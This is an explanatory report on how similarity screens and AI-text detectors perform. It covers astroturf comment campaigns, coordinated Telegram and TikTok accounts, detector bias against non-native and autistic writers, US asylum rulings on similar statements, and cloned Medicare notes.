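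CiviClick did not respond to the newspaper's requests for comment. Its chief executive, Chazz Clevinger, told the trade publication Campaigns & Elections that the company had conducted "aggressive omni-channel outreach" to more than half a million people in its database of advocates. Matt Klink, the consultant behind the campaign, said it educated residents about the rules and made it easy for them to tell board members their concerns. By their account, real residents chose to send the messages, but this does not explain the three denials.

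Agency insiders thought the emails almost certainly influenced the board, but the emails may not have decided the vote. Klink also counted almost 40 local governments and almost 100 business and community groups among the opponents. The region's US attorney had threatened a legal challenge.

A second California case involves fewer people, but the evidence is more direct. The San Francisco Chronicle confirmed that a campaign using Speak4, another platform with AI tools, sent Bay Area air regulators at least ten emails in people's names without their consent. *California Lawmakers Urge Attorney General to Investigate AI Astroturf Campaign*, a Sierra Club press release about both cases carried by CleanTechnica, announces that 22 state and local officials have asked for a formal investigation. The Sierra Club is an environmental group that supported the South Coast rules.

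A similarity screen could not have settled either case. If 20,000 members of a trade association read the same letter, agree with it and send it, the letters are identical but honest. If a company writes 20,000 different letters and signs them with the names of people who never saw them, a screen may find nothing, even though every letter is fraudulent. Fraud depends on whether the named people exist and agreed to the message. Similarity can still give an agency a reason to ask them, and it can help officials recognize that 20,000 letters contain only one argument, however many people sincerely support it.

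### Coordinated social media accounts

Researchers who look for coordinated accounts use shared links and the timing of posts as well as wording. Many strangers repeat the same slogan or react to the same news, but few repeatedly link to the same obscure website within minutes of each other. In their TikTok study, Luceri and colleagues found 16 accounts in August 2024 that posted identical videos within five minutes of one another. The accounts posted slightly different web addresses that all led to one page promoting a film associated with a US presidential candidate.

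Each signal can reveal accounts that another misses. When Luceri and colleagues searched by posting time alone, they found more members of the same group, including some that had not shared the link. They also gave less weight to popular hashtags and websites, because many unrelated people link to the same major newspaper. The study's weakness is that nobody knows for certain which accounts were coordinated, so the researchers had to judge from further clues, such as matching usernames.

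In *TeleTwin*, Antonakaki and Ioannidis (2026) avoided that problem by planting their own campaigns in real data. They collected about a million messages from 195 public Telegram channels, most of them covering the wars in Gaza and Iran, and added groups of five to 20 invented channels. They then tested whether detectors ranked the invented channels as more suspicious than the real ones. Detectors based on identical text, shared links or synchronized posting each worked almost perfectly against campaigns that left the matching trace, but did about as well as guessing against the others.

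Comparing posts by meaning worked better. It found every campaign in which each channel posted its message four times a day, even when half the channels wrote in Russian and half in English. But when each channel posted a vague message only once a day, an analyst who checked the ten most suspicious channels would have found at most one campaign member.

Lowering the threshold to find these quiet campaigns caused many false alarms. At a threshold that caught 80% of the channels in the hardest campaign to detect, the detector also flagged about 17% of real channels. It flagged 30% of those in a group that the researchers call alternative geopolitics, 2% of Palestinian and Arab channels and no Israeli ones. Some groups were very small, so the exact percentages are uncertain. The channels most at risk of being wrongly flagged relay the same news agencies or echo one another, which makes them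 similar for reasons unrelated to the planted campaign.

Antonakaki and Ioannidis also built a simulated Telegram in which a language model wrote the posts for both the ordinary channels and the campaign's channels. By the detector's measure, the ordinary channels were about 40 times as similar to one another as those in the real data. The detector had identified this type of campaign perfectly in the real data, but in the simulation, when given one campaign channel and one ordinary channel, it picked out the campaign channel only about 60% of the time. To catch 80% of the campaign's channels, it had to flag more than half of the ordinary ones.

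The simulation probably exaggerates the problem because a single model wrote everything in response to the same news reports. The campaign channels also published more ordinary posts than in the first test, which made those channels harder to spot.

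## Do AI-text detectors wrongly flag non-native writers?

Some AI-text detectors wrongly flag second-language writers far more often than native speakers, while others show no clear difference. The largest gaps come from tests of early tools on short English essays. The leading commercial detectors now flag almost no text from before ChatGPT, but they often flag human work that a language model has polished, and second-language writers have more reason to seek such help.

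### Why institutions use detectors

A similarity screen can only compare a text with others in its database. Hao (2026), in *Detecting AI-Generated Essays in Writing Assessment*, points out that a chatbot's essay is often a new composition with no close match in any database.

Hao, who works at ETS, which runs the TOEFL English test, describes an exception for exams with only a few fixed questions. Examiners can have a model write a couple of hundred essays on each question in advance, then look for submissions that overlap with them. Dickey does much the same with programming assignments. The method probably suits exams better than personal statements, because applicants each give the chatbot different facts about their lives.

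In most other cases, an institution that has only the finished text must judge suspected AI use from the writing. *The misclassification of autistic writing as AI-generated* (Chambers and Kelley, 2026) cites a 2024 survey in which two thirds of American teachers said they regularly used AI-text detectors. It also cites a 2023 survey in which 10% of American teenagers said someone had falsely accused them of using AI for an assignment. Black teenagers reported this twice as often as white and Latino teenagers. These are the students' own accounts, and it is unclear how many of the accusations began with a detector rather than a teacher's hunch.

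### How detectors work

A language model writes by estimating how likely each possible next word is, and chatbots usually choose likely ones. A program can use the same estimates to measure how predictable an existing text is. The usual measure is perplexity, which for a text of N words is

$$\text{perplexity}=\exp\left(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log P(w_i\mid w_1,\dots,w_{i-1})\right)$$

Here P is the probability that the model gives each word based on the words before it. (In practice, models work with tokens, which are words or pieces of words.) *Different Time, Different Language* (Al Ali, Helcl and Libovický, 2026) leaves out the exponential and calls the result entropy. On both measures, a low value means the text is easy to predict.

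Suppose a model gives four words in a row probabilities of 0.5, 0.25, 0.5 and 0.25. Their perplexity is 2.8. If the writer replaces the last word with a rarer one that has a probability of 0.01, perplexity rises to 6.3. People with a small English vocabulary have fewer rare words to choose from, so their writing can be as predictable as a chatbot's. But mistakes make writing less predictable. If the last word is instead a misspelling with a probability of 0.001, perplexity rises to 11.2.

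*Style as a Confound* (Park, Jeong and Kim, 2026) divides detectors into three kinds. One is token-statistics detectors, which use measures like perplexity directly. They average the probability or rank of each word under one model and flag any text that is more predictable than a set limit. This approach can mistake human writing for AI text because some human genres are also very predictable. In the Czech texts that Al Ali and colleagues studied, thesis abstracts from before ChatGPT had an average entropy of 2.34, much closer to GPT-4o's imitations of published Czech writing (2.14) than to essays by native schoolchildren (3.19).

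Zero-shot detectors try to avoid this problem by comparing probabilities, and they need no labeled examples of human and machine writing. DetectGPT, for instance, makes small changes to a text and measures how they affect its probability. Almost any change to a sentence written by a model lowers its probability, while changes to a human sentence have less consistent effects. Binoculars compares the probabilities that two models give the same text.

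Trained classifiers learn from large collections of texts that developers have labeled as human-written or machine-written. Some use features that people can inspect, such as sentence length or perplexity. Others learn from the raw text. Hao says this usually makes them slightly more accurate, but also harder to explain and more likely to fail on new topics, genres or language models.

A classifier doesn't have to rely on predictability, but *Amplifying, Not Learning* (2026) concludes that trained detectors, much like zero-shot ones, mostly respond to how typical a text is. Al Ali and colleagues found that entropy correlated only weakly with the scores of the detectors they tested, with average correlations no stronger than 0.2. These findings could both be right, because entropy under one small model is only a rough measure of how typical a text is.

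### The 2023 study

The best-known evidence of bias is *GPT detectors are biased against non-native English writers* (Liang, Yuksekgonul and colleagues, 2023), which tested seven detectors on 91 TOEFL essays from a Chinese educational forum and 88 essays by American eighth graders. On average, the detectors flagged 61% of the TOEFL essays and 5% of the American ones as AI-generated. Of the 91 TOEFL essays, 89 were flagged by at least one detector and 18 by all seven. Those 18 had lower perplexity than the rest.

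To test whether vocabulary was responsible, the researchers asked ChatGPT to make the word choices in the TOEFL essays sound more like a native speaker's. The average share of essays flagged fell from 61% to 12%. When ChatGPT simplified the vocabulary of the American essays, the share rose from 5% to 57%. Because ChatGPT had altered the American essays, the flags on them were not clearly mistakes. But its changes to the TOEFL essays made flags much rarer, so vocabulary is a more likely explanation for both results than ChatGPT's involvement. Detectors therefore give honest writers a perverse incentive to use AI, which could lower their risk of a false accusation.

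Liang and colleagues also measured the perplexity of abstracts from 1,574 papers accepted at a machine learning conference, all submitted before ChatGPT's release. Abstracts by authors in countries where English is not the native language had lower perplexity, even among papers with similar review scores. The evidence is modest (p = 0.033 after adjusting for review scores), and an author's country is an imperfect guide to their native language.

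The main comparison is also weaker than it looks, because the two groups of writers differed in more than their first language. The eighth graders were about 13 and were not answering TOEFL questions. Eighth graders also make spelling mistakes, which raise perplexity and make a text look more human to a detector. The samples were small, and most of the detectors relied on GPT-2, a 2019 model. The study is strong evidence that those seven tools were unsafe for essays of this kind, but much weaker evidence about current detectors.

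Later summaries can make the problem seem more settled than it is. *The impact of generative artificial intelligence tools on assessment equity*, a systematic review about medical students, reports that across six experiments, detectors wrongly flagged a median of 55.7% of texts by non-native students and 3.2% of those by native speakers. It concludes that a non-native student is about 17 times as likely to face a false accusation. A university cannot apply that ratio to its own detector, because error rates vary greatly between tools.

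### Czech essays and a newer detector

Al Ali and colleagues repeated the test in Czech and found the opposite pattern in perplexity. Essays by 450 learners of Czech had an average entropy of 3.48, compared with 3.19 for the same number of essays by native schoolchildren. Their method does not explain the difference, because when they applied it to the English essays from 2023, the TOEFL essays were again more predictable, at 2.50, than the American ones, at 2.99.

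The researchers attribute the reversal to mistakes. Czech words change their endings according to their role in a sentence, and a wrong ending is hard for a model to predict. The learners' errors outweighed the effect of their limited vocabulary. The essays' entropy fell as learners became more proficient, which suggests that perplexity-based detectors are most likely to wrongly flag people who write plainly but correctly.

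Al Ali and colleagues then tested two detectors they had trained and a commercial one, Plagramme. They found no consistent bias against learners of Czech. Plagramme wrongly flagged 2 of 100 essays by learners and 1 of 100 by native schoolchildren.

The homemade detectors are less reassuring because they made so many mistakes about everyone. One of them flagged 48% of the learners' essays and 28% of the native children's, but this apparent bias came from a difference in formatting. The native children's essays contained non-breaking spaces, a special character that keeps two words on the same line, and the detector had learned to associate rare characters with human writing. When the researchers replaced the non-breaking spaces with ordinary ones, the detector flagged 58% of the native children's essays. A trivial formatting difference between two collections can therefore create an apparent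 bias or hide a real one.

Plagramme did much worse on the English essays from 2023. It flagged 23.1% of the TOEFL essays and none of the American ones. The best detector in the original study flagged 48% of the TOEFL essays, so Plagramme did better, but 21 of the 91 TOEFL writers would still be falsely accused. Plagramme's scores on these essays had almost no correlation with entropy, so low perplexity does not explain the gap. Test takers may memorize stock phrases that chatbots also use often, but the researchers did not test this explanation.

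Al Ali and colleagues conclude that bias depends on the language. In their results, the same commercial detector treated the two groups almost equally in Czech but very unequally in English.

### What human editing does to the scores

Groups of writers may differ in more than their native language, so Park and colleagues compared each document by a non-native writer with a version that a native-speaking editor had corrected. The 135,389 documents came from Wordvice, an English editing company where one of the researchers works. More than a third had been submitted to its admissions editing service. Wordvice allowed its editors to use AI only to catch mechanical errors, such as faulty punctuation.

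The researchers ran 13 publicly available detectors on both versions. The table shows the share of documents from 2018 to 2022 that each of eight detectors flagged. Nearly all of these flags must be mistakes, because the documents predate ChatGPT.

| Detector | Kind | Flagged before editing | Flagged after editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log-likelihood | Token statistics | 99.8% | 99.9% |
| OpenAI's RoBERTa detector | Trained classifier | 93.1% | 93.9% |
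| RADAR | Trained classifier | 88.3% | 86.4% |
| Fast-DetectGPT | Zero-shot | 25.2% | 31.6% |
| LastDE+ | Zero-shot | 19.9% | 27.3% |
| MAGE | Trained classifier | 16.7% | 7.6% |
| BiScope | Zero-shot | 0.6% | 0.3% |
| Binoculars | Zero-shot | 0.0% | 0.1% |

The false positive rate ranged from 0% to 100% across the 13 detectors. Paying for human editing would have made some detectors, such as Fast-DetectGPT, more likely to flag a writer and others, such as MAGE, less likely. The effect grew with the amount of editing. MAGE's average score, on a scale from 0 to 1, fell by 0.03 for the least edited fifth of documents and by 0.21 for the most edited fifth. Still, the amount of editing explained no more than about 4% of the variation in how any detector's scores changed.

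The rates near 100% result mostly from where the researchers set the cut-off. They converted every detector's output to a score between 0 and 1 and flagged anything above 0.5. For the log-likelihood detector, a score of 0.5 corresponds to an average log-probability of −5 per word, or a typical probability of about 0.7% per word. The original manuscripts averaged 0.98, or roughly 5% per word. The American eighth graders' entropy of 2.99 also works out at about 5%, although Al Ali and colleagues measured it with a model they chose themselves. A cut-off of 0.7% would probably flag nearly any fluent English, whoever wrote it.

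Park and colleagues acknowledge that the false positive rates depend on the cut-off. Their study had no native writers for comparison, so it cannot show that detectors wrongly flag non-native writers more often than native ones. It also included no machine-written text, so Binoculars' near-perfect record is hard to interpret, because a detector that never flagged anything would do equally well.

The changes in score are better evidence. They show that several detectors respond to how polished a text is, even when its author and content stay the same. But they do not show that detectors in general penalize unpolished English. After editing, average scores rose for ten of the 13 detectors, though often only slightly, and fell for the other three.

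### Why the results conflict

Much of the disagreement comes from the choice of detector. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026) compared two detectors on 20,100 web pages from a control period that the researchers treat as free of AI text. An open model flagged 1,593 of them, or 8%. Pangram 4, a recent commercial detector, flagged two, neither of which the open model had flagged. In *Synthetic Sources?* (2026), Pangram and GPTZero both correctly classified all 200 human texts in a sample from a public benchmark. With a sample of that size, the true false positive rate could still be up to about 1.5%, which is far below the rates of 2023.

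Unlike those tests, a study by Isley and colleagues compared native and non-native writers. It found no evidence that GPTZero's false positive rate was higher for international applicants or those who took the TOEFL or IELTS, although wrong flags were so rare before ChatGPT that a small difference would be hard to see. By contrast, *Same Origin, Different Verdicts* (2026) cites Stowe and colleagues' test of 16 systems, which found more flags on essays by English learners. *BAID* (2025), which introduces a benchmark for measuring detector bias by traits such as age, dialect and grade level, describes research on the subject as sparse.

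A stricter cut-off protects every group but misses more machine-written text. A detector that flags only 0.5% of human texts overall has less room to treat groups very differently. *Same Origin, Different Verdicts* also describes an audit by Jabarian and Imas of four detectors on 1,992 texts from six everyday genres. Open detectors wrongly flagged up to 78% of the human texts. When the auditors allowed a false positive rate of no more than 0.5%, only one commercial detector could still detect machine-written text effectively.

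Short texts give a detector less evidence. In *Limits of LLM Text Detectors in Education*, Gehring and Paaßen (2025) cut essays of about 300 words in stages to 50 words, and all four detectors they tested became less accurate. Chambers and Kelley report that Turnitin found a significant difference between native and non-native writers only in texts below its recommended minimum of 300 words. Turnitin was testing its own product, but the result fits the other evidence. The three answers in UCAS's new format share 4,000 characters, an average of only about 200 words each, so a university that ran them through a detector one at a time would be working below Turnitin's minimum.

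Genre may matter even more. OpenAI's RoBERTa detector flagged 93% of the manuscripts in the editing study. Chambers and Kelley used the same type of OpenAI detector with the same cut-off of 0.5, and it flagged only 1.7% of Reddit posts. Academic prose is more formal and predictable than a Reddit post, but the gap may also reflect differences in how the two teams set up the software.

Finally, test results go out of date. Liang and colleagues published the 91 TOEFL essays online in 2023, so developers can now include them when they retrain their detectors. A good result on those essays therefore proves less than it would have in 2023. Newer human texts are also hard to use for testing, because researchers can rarely be sure that a person wrote a text unaided after November 2022.

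### Autistic writers

Detectors may also wrongly flag autistic writers. Several autistic people have described being falsely accused of using AI, including a professor whose emails someone mistook for a chatbot's. Chambers and Kelley tested whether a detector makes the same mistake. They collected about 60,000 Reddit posts, at most one per user. Some came from 13 forums for autistic people and the rest from 12 general forums with similar personal stories and requests for advice.

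The detector flagged 1.9% of the posts from the autism forums and 1.5% of the others. After adjusting for differences such as post length, the researchers found that the odds of a flag were about 25% higher for posts from the autism forums. They then removed posts shorter than 300 words and cut the rest to 300. The rates were then 1.7% and 1.2%, a difference of about five posts in every thousand.

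Perplexity and variation in sentence length were about the same in both groups, so neither explains the difference. Topic might explain it, since the researchers matched the forums more carefully for style than for topic. They also had to infer who was autistic from where people posted. Chambers and Kelley argue that the true gap is therefore larger than the measured one, because each group contains some people who belong in the other. They would be right if the forums differed in no other way.

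The study used only one detector, which OpenAI released in 2019 to recognize GPT-2 text. The study's results are a good reason to test current detectors on autistic writers, but they don't show how those detectors behave.

### When the detector is right and the writer is innocent

Tests of bias usually measure how often a detector flags text that a person wrote alone. But many institutions allow some AI help, so a detector can correctly identify that help in the work of someone who broke no rule. This differs from a false positive on human text, and a more accurate detector would not solve it.

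In *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity*, Karr, Khvatskii and colleagues (2026) measured both. They took 642 published abstracts in chemistry, computer science, political science and theology, about half from 2013 to 2015 and the rest from 2023 to 2025. They then had Gemini 3 Flash produce several new versions of each, including one refined from the existing abstract and one written from the article alone. The table shows how many abstracts two commercial detectors flagged at a cut-off of 0.5.

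| Detector and period | Original abstract | Refined by the model | Written by the model from the article |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pangram, 2013–15 | 0% | 64% | 97% |
| GPTZero, 2013–15 | 0% | 38% | 84% |
| Pangram, 2023–25 | 15% | 80% | 97% |
| GPTZero, 2023–25 | 9% | 49% | 85% |

Neither detector flagged any of the 306 older originals, which puts the false positive rate on text of this kind below about 1%. But they flagged 38 to 80% of the refined abstracts, even though a researcher had done the work and written the first draft. Raising the cut-off from 0.4 to 0.6 lowered the share of recent refined abstracts that Pangram flagged only from 85% to 80%, and GPTZero's share stayed at 48 or 49%.

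Karr and colleagues call these edits "light" and treat them as a stand-in for help that guidelines allow. But the instructions went further, requiring the model to make at least some changes, improve the prose and make it sound more human, rather than only correct grammar. The results therefore show what may happen to someone who asks a chatbot to polish a whole text, and probably overstate the risk for someone who accepts a few corrections.

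GPTZero's "AI written" category includes human text that an AI has rewritten, so a flag on a polished text is not necessarily an error by the developer's own standards. The problem arises when a university treats that label as evidence that the applicant had no ideas of their own. Of the two detectors, Pangram was better at telling original abstracts from refined ones, and for the same reason it flagged more of the refined ones.

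Gehring and Paaßen tested help that was closer to proofreading. They gave language models more than 900 student essays written before ChatGPT and told them to make only small improvements to grammar and language while keeping the structure and content. They also had models rewrite essays freely or write new ones. They then set each detector to flag no more than 5% of the acceptable essays, and varied the definition of "acceptable" to match different university rules.

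When the rules allowed only unaided essays, the best classifier caught 91% of the essays that broke them. When the rules also allowed small AI corrections, it caught only a little over 40%. Fast-DetectGPT's detection rate fell less, from 74% to 63%, and to 55% when full rewrites were allowed too. Detection fell because the scores of corrected essays overlapped too much with those of essays that broke the rules. The corrections may have gone beyond proofreading, because the request that accompanied each essay still included the instruction "Rewrite this text".

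It is hard to interpret a flag without knowing how the writer produced the text. In Karr and colleagues' study, Pangram flagged 27% of the original theology abstracts from 2023 to 2025 but only 2% of those in chemistry. The researchers take such differences as a sign that detectors behave unevenly across fields. But Pangram flagged none of the 74 theology abstracts from 2013 to 2015, so the field's traditional style does not seem to be the cause. More likely, many recent theology authors had used AI, which their journals may have allowed.

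The study also found that texts with more long words and academic vocabulary got higher scores. This appears to reverse the 2023 result, in which detectors flagged plain vocabulary. However, the analysis combined the original texts with the model's versions. If the model tends to add academic words, that would produce the correlation even if the detectors treated all human writing alike. It would therefore be premature to advise non-native writers to simplify their English, and advising them to enrich it was also risky.

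Both detectors missed most of the deliberately disguised text, so honest people who openly accept help may be more likely to get into trouble than people who set out to deceive.

### What "biased" means for current tools

A detector is biased in the most direct sense if it wrongly flags human-written texts by one group more often than those by another. The early English-language tools were clearly biased in this sense, and Plagramme's results on the TOEFL essays show that a newer commercial detector can be too. The admissions data point the other way for GPTZero. An institution would need results for the exact tool, version and cut-off it plans to use, on texts of the same length and type as its own.

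GPTZero flagged far more international than domestic applicants in 2025, but this doesn't establish that it wrongly flags non-native writers more often, because the groups could have differed in how much they used AI. A better test is to run the detector on essays written before ChatGPT and compare the groups' false positive rates. When those rates are low, the test requires large samples. Researchers would need about 4,700 essays from each group to have a good chance of telling a rate of 1% from one of 0.5%. The 91 TOEFL essays were enough to show a gap of more than 50 percentage points, but too few to detect a gap of half a point.

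If the rules allow AI polishing, a detector can produce very unequal results even when its false positive rate for each kind of text is the same for native and non-native writers. Suppose it flags 1% of unaided texts and 64% of polished ones, whoever the author is. If 60% of non-native writers and 30% of native speakers use AI to polish their work, it will flag about 39% of the non-native writers and 20% of the native speakers, though none of them will have broken a rule. These usage rates are invented, but any difference in usage between the groups would have a similar effect.

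Whether this second kind of inequality counts as bias depends on how the institution uses the result. If the institution bans all AI assistance and enforces the ban on everyone, the detector is flagging what the institution prohibits. If it allows applicants to polish their English with AI but then treats a flag as proof in a misconduct hearing, it penalizes non-native writers for using help it had allowed.

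## When may an institution treat a similar text as evidence of fraud?

A similar text can justify an investigation, but it is fair evidence of fraud only after the institution has shown the person the matching passages and considered innocent explanations. US asylum law comes close to requiring this of immigration judges. Medicare auditors and universities also act on suspicious text, but the rules differ on what a flag can lead to and who has to explain it.

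### Asylum fraud and text-matching software

People who apply for asylum in the United States must show that they have suffered persecution or have a well-founded fear of it. Their own account is often the main evidence, so a dishonest preparer can sell one invented story to many clients. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported in 2015 that officials had granted asylum to more than 3,700 people connected to lawyers and preparers convicted in a New York fraud investigation. Some of those people may have been honest clients with genuine claims. GAO recommended that US Citizenship and Immigration Services (USCIS), which decides many asylum applications, give its staff tools to find patterns of fraud across applications.

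One such tool is Asylum Text Analytics. The Department of Homeland Security's *Artificial Intelligence Use Case Inventory* (2025) describes it as software that scans the narrative sections of asylum forms for "common language patterns" to find plagiarism. In January 2025 the inventory listed it as in operation.

A later version of the inventory lists a Sentence Similarity Model, according to *What Employers Should Know About USCIS’s Use of Artificial Intelligence*, an article by Alma, a company that manages immigration cases for employers. This model also looks for similar language across applications, and officers decide what to do about the results. The two descriptions are so alike that the model may have replaced the older tool, or may be the same tool under a new name.

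The model was probably still in use in mid-2026. FedScoop's *Homeland Security’s updated AI inventory raises more questions than it answers* (2026) reports that the department updated the inventory in July and had retired four tools since January, none of them a USCIS text screen. Federal rules require testing, staff training and an appeal process for "high-impact" tools, those that can serve as a principal basis for decisions affecting people's rights or safety. The department may conclude that these requirements do not apply to a text screen if it regards the screen as only a source of leads for officers.

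Nobody outside the government knows how often these tools are wrong. Refugees International, an advocacy group, asked in December 2022 for records on how officials had trained Asylum Text Analytics and how officers used its reports. Two years later it sued for them, as it explains in *Harvard Law Clinic and Jenner & Block LLP Sue for Information*. The group is particularly concerned about applicants without lawyers, who must complete the form in English even if they do not speak it. They may rely on stock phrases or copy the wording of a sample application to describe real events.

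### The three steps in *Matter of R-K-K-*

The leading decision on similar asylum statements is the Board of Immigration Appeals' *Matter of R-K-K-* (2015). The Board hears appeals from immigration judges, and its published decisions bind them. It held that a judge may use similarities between different people's cases as a reason to disbelieve an applicant, but only after taking three steps:

1. Tell the applicant which similarities matter and why, and provide copies of the statements.
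2. Give the applicant a reasonable opportunity to explain them, with extra time to gather evidence if appropriate.
3. Decide whether the applicant is credible in light of all the evidence.

The judge has to take each step on the record so that a higher court can check it.

The case concerned a man from India who said police had twice arrested and beaten him. His brother had won asylum with a very similar story two years before the man applied. The brothers gave the same times of the evening for their arrests, although they dated them years apart. Both wrote that they would "start shivering" at the memory, and both misspelled "believe" in the same way. The man also wrote "we" and "us" about beatings he said he had suffered alone. His brother had used those words too, but in a statement that also covered his wife's arrest. Gaps in the man's statement suggested someone had deleted words from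 the brother's version.

The man said that he and his brother had similar backgrounds and had used the same transcriber, who might have added his own style. The judge gave the man about three months to find the transcriber, but he never produced him. The brother also changed his account of how the transcriber had prepared the statement. The Board upheld the judge's decision to reject the claim.

A shared transcriber could easily explain why a favorite phrase appears in both statements, but not why a man arrested alone would call himself "we". The "we" is therefore very strong evidence that someone reused the brother's text. It is weaker evidence that the arrests never happened, because a careless transcriber could have used the brother's statement as a template for a true story. The judge had to decide between these explanations using the rest of the evidence, and the man provided little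 to support his.

The Board based its steps on *Mei Chai Ye*, a 2007 case in which a judge found 23 places where two Chinese applicants' statements were strikingly similar. The appeals court listed innocent explanations a judge should consider. The similarities might be coincidental. Applicants might have put true information into the same template, or told their stories to a scrivener who always wrote in the same way. One translator might have made different accounts sound alike. Or someone else might have copied the applicant's true story.

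### How courts have applied the steps

In *Gjuraj v. Garland* (2023), the Second Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers New York, upheld the rejection of an Albanian man's claim. The government had questioned him about similarities with other applications, and the judge had given him 60 days to study them and respond in writing. He gave conflicting accounts of whether he or an immigration consultant had written his statement. His medical report also resembled one from another case, and the date on his mother's death certificate did not match the one he had given.

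The court's order does not quote the matching passages, so readers can tell that the judge followed the steps but not how strong the match was. The court would overturn the judge's findings only if the evidence compelled any reasonable person to disagree. The applicant's two other requests for protection relied on the same story, so losing on credibility was enough to defeat them too.

The applicant in the Ninth Circuit's *Di Wang v. Merrick Garland* (2022) had more success. Wang said that Chinese officials had forced her to have an abortion. USCIS told her in a letter that her account was too similar to others and quoted short excerpts from them. The immigration judge did not give her copies of the other statements, and he did not detail the similarities that worried him until his written decision, when it was too late for her to respond.

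The Ninth Circuit, which covers California and other western states, sent the case back. It pointed out that the excerpts did not show the surrounding text, the date or the translator's name. Without these, Wang could not tell whether she and the others had used the same translator.

The most important case on what counts as a similarity is the Ninth Circuit's *Singh v. Garland* (2024). Singh said members of a rival party had attacked him twice in Punjab because he campaigned for a Sikh separatist party. The government compared his statement with 20 anonymous ones from other Indian applicants. It made a chart with columns such as "Respondent hanging posters", "Police refuse complaint" and "Family sends them to USA", and ticked the events each statement included. The judge called the accounts "essentially identical" and disbelieved Singh.

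The Ninth Circuit ruled that the judge had misapplied *R-K-K-*, which concerns similar descriptions rather than merely similar events. If a party's members really do beat up their rivals in the same way, honest victims will tell similar stories. The government admitted that Singh's wording and structure differed substantially from those of the other statements. The judge had also overlooked that only three of the 20 statements described attacks on members of Singh's party by the party he accused.

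The court also objected that nobody knew how the government had chosen the 20 statements. If an honest account has a 1 in 500 chance of matching most of the columns in the chart, a search through 10,000 files would turn up about 20 such accounts. The judge could infer very little about Singh from those 20, however impressive they looked together, without knowing how many files the government had searched.

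One of the three judges disagreed, arguing that *R-K-K-* was not limited to similar language and that the majority had invented new requirements for choosing the comparison statements. His objection has some merit, because the Board had said that repeating "unique factual circumstances" could also raise doubts. The majority accepted that distinctive facts can matter but found nothing distinctive in the chart. It sent the case back for a new decision without finding that Singh had told the truth.

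### Why a shared assistant weakens the inference

An AI assistant can supply a template, write the statement and translate it, so two men who describe their arrests to the same chatbot in Punjabi may end up with similar English statements. Under *R-K-K-*, judges must already consider whether a shared human helper explains the similarities, and it would be hard to justify ignoring the same explanation just because the helper is software.

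However, the explanation may be harder to prove when an applicant used a chatbot. A human transcriber can testify about how a statement was written, and the transcriber's absence counted against the man in *R-K-K-*. A chatbot user would need other evidence, such as a saved conversation.

Assistants also change which similarities are informative. The identical misspellings in *R-K-K-* were good evidence of copying because two writers rarely make the same series of mistakes. A chatbot would probably correct such mistakes in both copied and honest statements. More of the remaining similarities would then come from the assistant itself, such as smooth transitions and standard expressions of fear.

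Unusual facts are still informative. In one case the Board cited, an applicant and his cousin both described a beating with a bundle of wires attached to a tennis ball. Two honest strangers are very unlikely to report the same improvised weapon. This evidence is now a little less certain, because a chatbot asked to make a story more vivid might add details the applicant never mentioned.

Under *Singh*, similar accounts of ordinary events are not enough to show fraud, and similar ordinary phrasing is also weaker evidence when people use the same AI assistants. A government lawyer therefore has to rely more on odd details, mistakes that make sense only in someone else's story, or evidence from outside the text.

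None of these rulings deals with an applicant who used AI to write or translate a statement. In *Matter of Sethi* (2026), the Board suspended a lawyer for filing a brief that contained AI hallucinations and making false statements about it. The decision does not address how a judge should treat two applicants whose honest statements are alike because both used a chatbot.

### Changes to the asylum rules in 2026

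The Board has since made it easier for the government to use anonymous comparison statements. *BIA and AG Precedents Since January 2025* (Immigration Policy Tracking Project, 2026) summarizes *Matter of V-S-A-*, which held that removing names and other identifying details adequately protects the other applicants' privacy. The government also does not have to make those applicants available for cross-examination before a judge considers their statements.

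This does not fully answer the concern in *Singh* about fairness to the person accused. The government had removed the names, places and dates from the 20 statements, so Singh could not find out whether he had anything in common with their writers that might explain the match. Naming the translator or preparer would reduce this problem while still protecting the writers' privacy, as long as it did not identify anyone else.

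The Board of Immigration Appeals has also overturned several decisions in which judges had believed applicants. *Matter of E-N-N-* (2026) held that a judge had made a clear error by finding someone credible without addressing inconsistencies and implausible claims. *Matter of A-Q-R-K-* sent back an Afghan man's asylum grant for similar reasons, and in September the Attorney General made that decision binding on judges nationwide. AfghanEvac's *Matter of A-Q-R-K-* (2026), an explainer by a group that supports Afghan allies of the United States, notes that the legal test for credibility has not changed. But judges now have to write more to justify believing an applicant when the record contains inconsistencies.

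These cases concern contradictions within one person's evidence, but they may still affect an applicant whose statement matches other people's. According to the Immigration Policy Tracking Project, the Board ruled in *Matter of S-N-K-C-* that a judge should not have believed someone who completely changed a claim shortly before the hearing without an adequate explanation. If a preparer gave an applicant a generic story and she replaced it with a more accurate one before her hearing, she would need to explain who wrote the first version and why it was wrong.

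The biggest procedural change is USCIS's *Affirmative Asylum Referrals Without Interview* (2026), a rule that took effect on July 28. USCIS used to offer every applicant an interview. Officers can now refer some cases to immigration court based on the documents alone, and they no longer have to assess the applicant's credibility in the referral letter. The agency estimates that this could affect about 132,000 new applicants a year and up to 444,724 of the 1.4 million people already waiting. These figures exclude people whom officers refer because their claims seem too weak on the merits. The agency has no estimate for that group.

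The rule does not mention text similarity as a reason for a referral, but an interview lets an officer ask about a match and lets the applicant explain it. Without an interview, an applicant could arrive in court without knowing that software had flagged the statement. The judge would have to disclose the match before using it in a credibility finding. But the Immigration Policy Tracking Project's *DHS allows asylum officers to bypass some interviews* (2026) points to a footnote in the rule saying that judges may also deny some of these cases "without a hearing". If a judge did so for another reason, the applicant might never learn about the match.

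USCIS argues that interviews in these cases waste time because the court would have to repeat the work. It expects to refer few people who deserved asylum, since officers still read the file and can offer an interview. In a legal challenge to the rule, Immigration Equality (2026) argues that officers cannot judge an application properly without an interview because the applicant's testimony is the most important evidence.

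### Cloned medical notes

Doctors in the United States must keep notes that support the bills they send to Medicare, the public health insurance program for older and disabled people. A "cloned" note repeats earlier text from the same patient's last visit or another patient's record. Electronic records make this easy. In a 2014 report, the inspector general of the Department of Health and Human Services warned that copying text without updating it can put false information into a patient's record and lead to improper charges. The inspector general also found that some contractors who review Medicare claims could not tell when a doctor had copied text.

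Medicare contractors have warned doctors that they may refuse payment when notes contain nothing specific to the patient. Refusing payment for this reason is different from alleging fraud. If a doctor pastes the same paragraph into 40 notes, the notes may fail to show that each patient needed the treatment, even if all 40 did. To prove civil fraud under the False Claims Act, the government has to show that the doctor knew the bills were false, deliberately avoided finding out, or recklessly ignored the risk.

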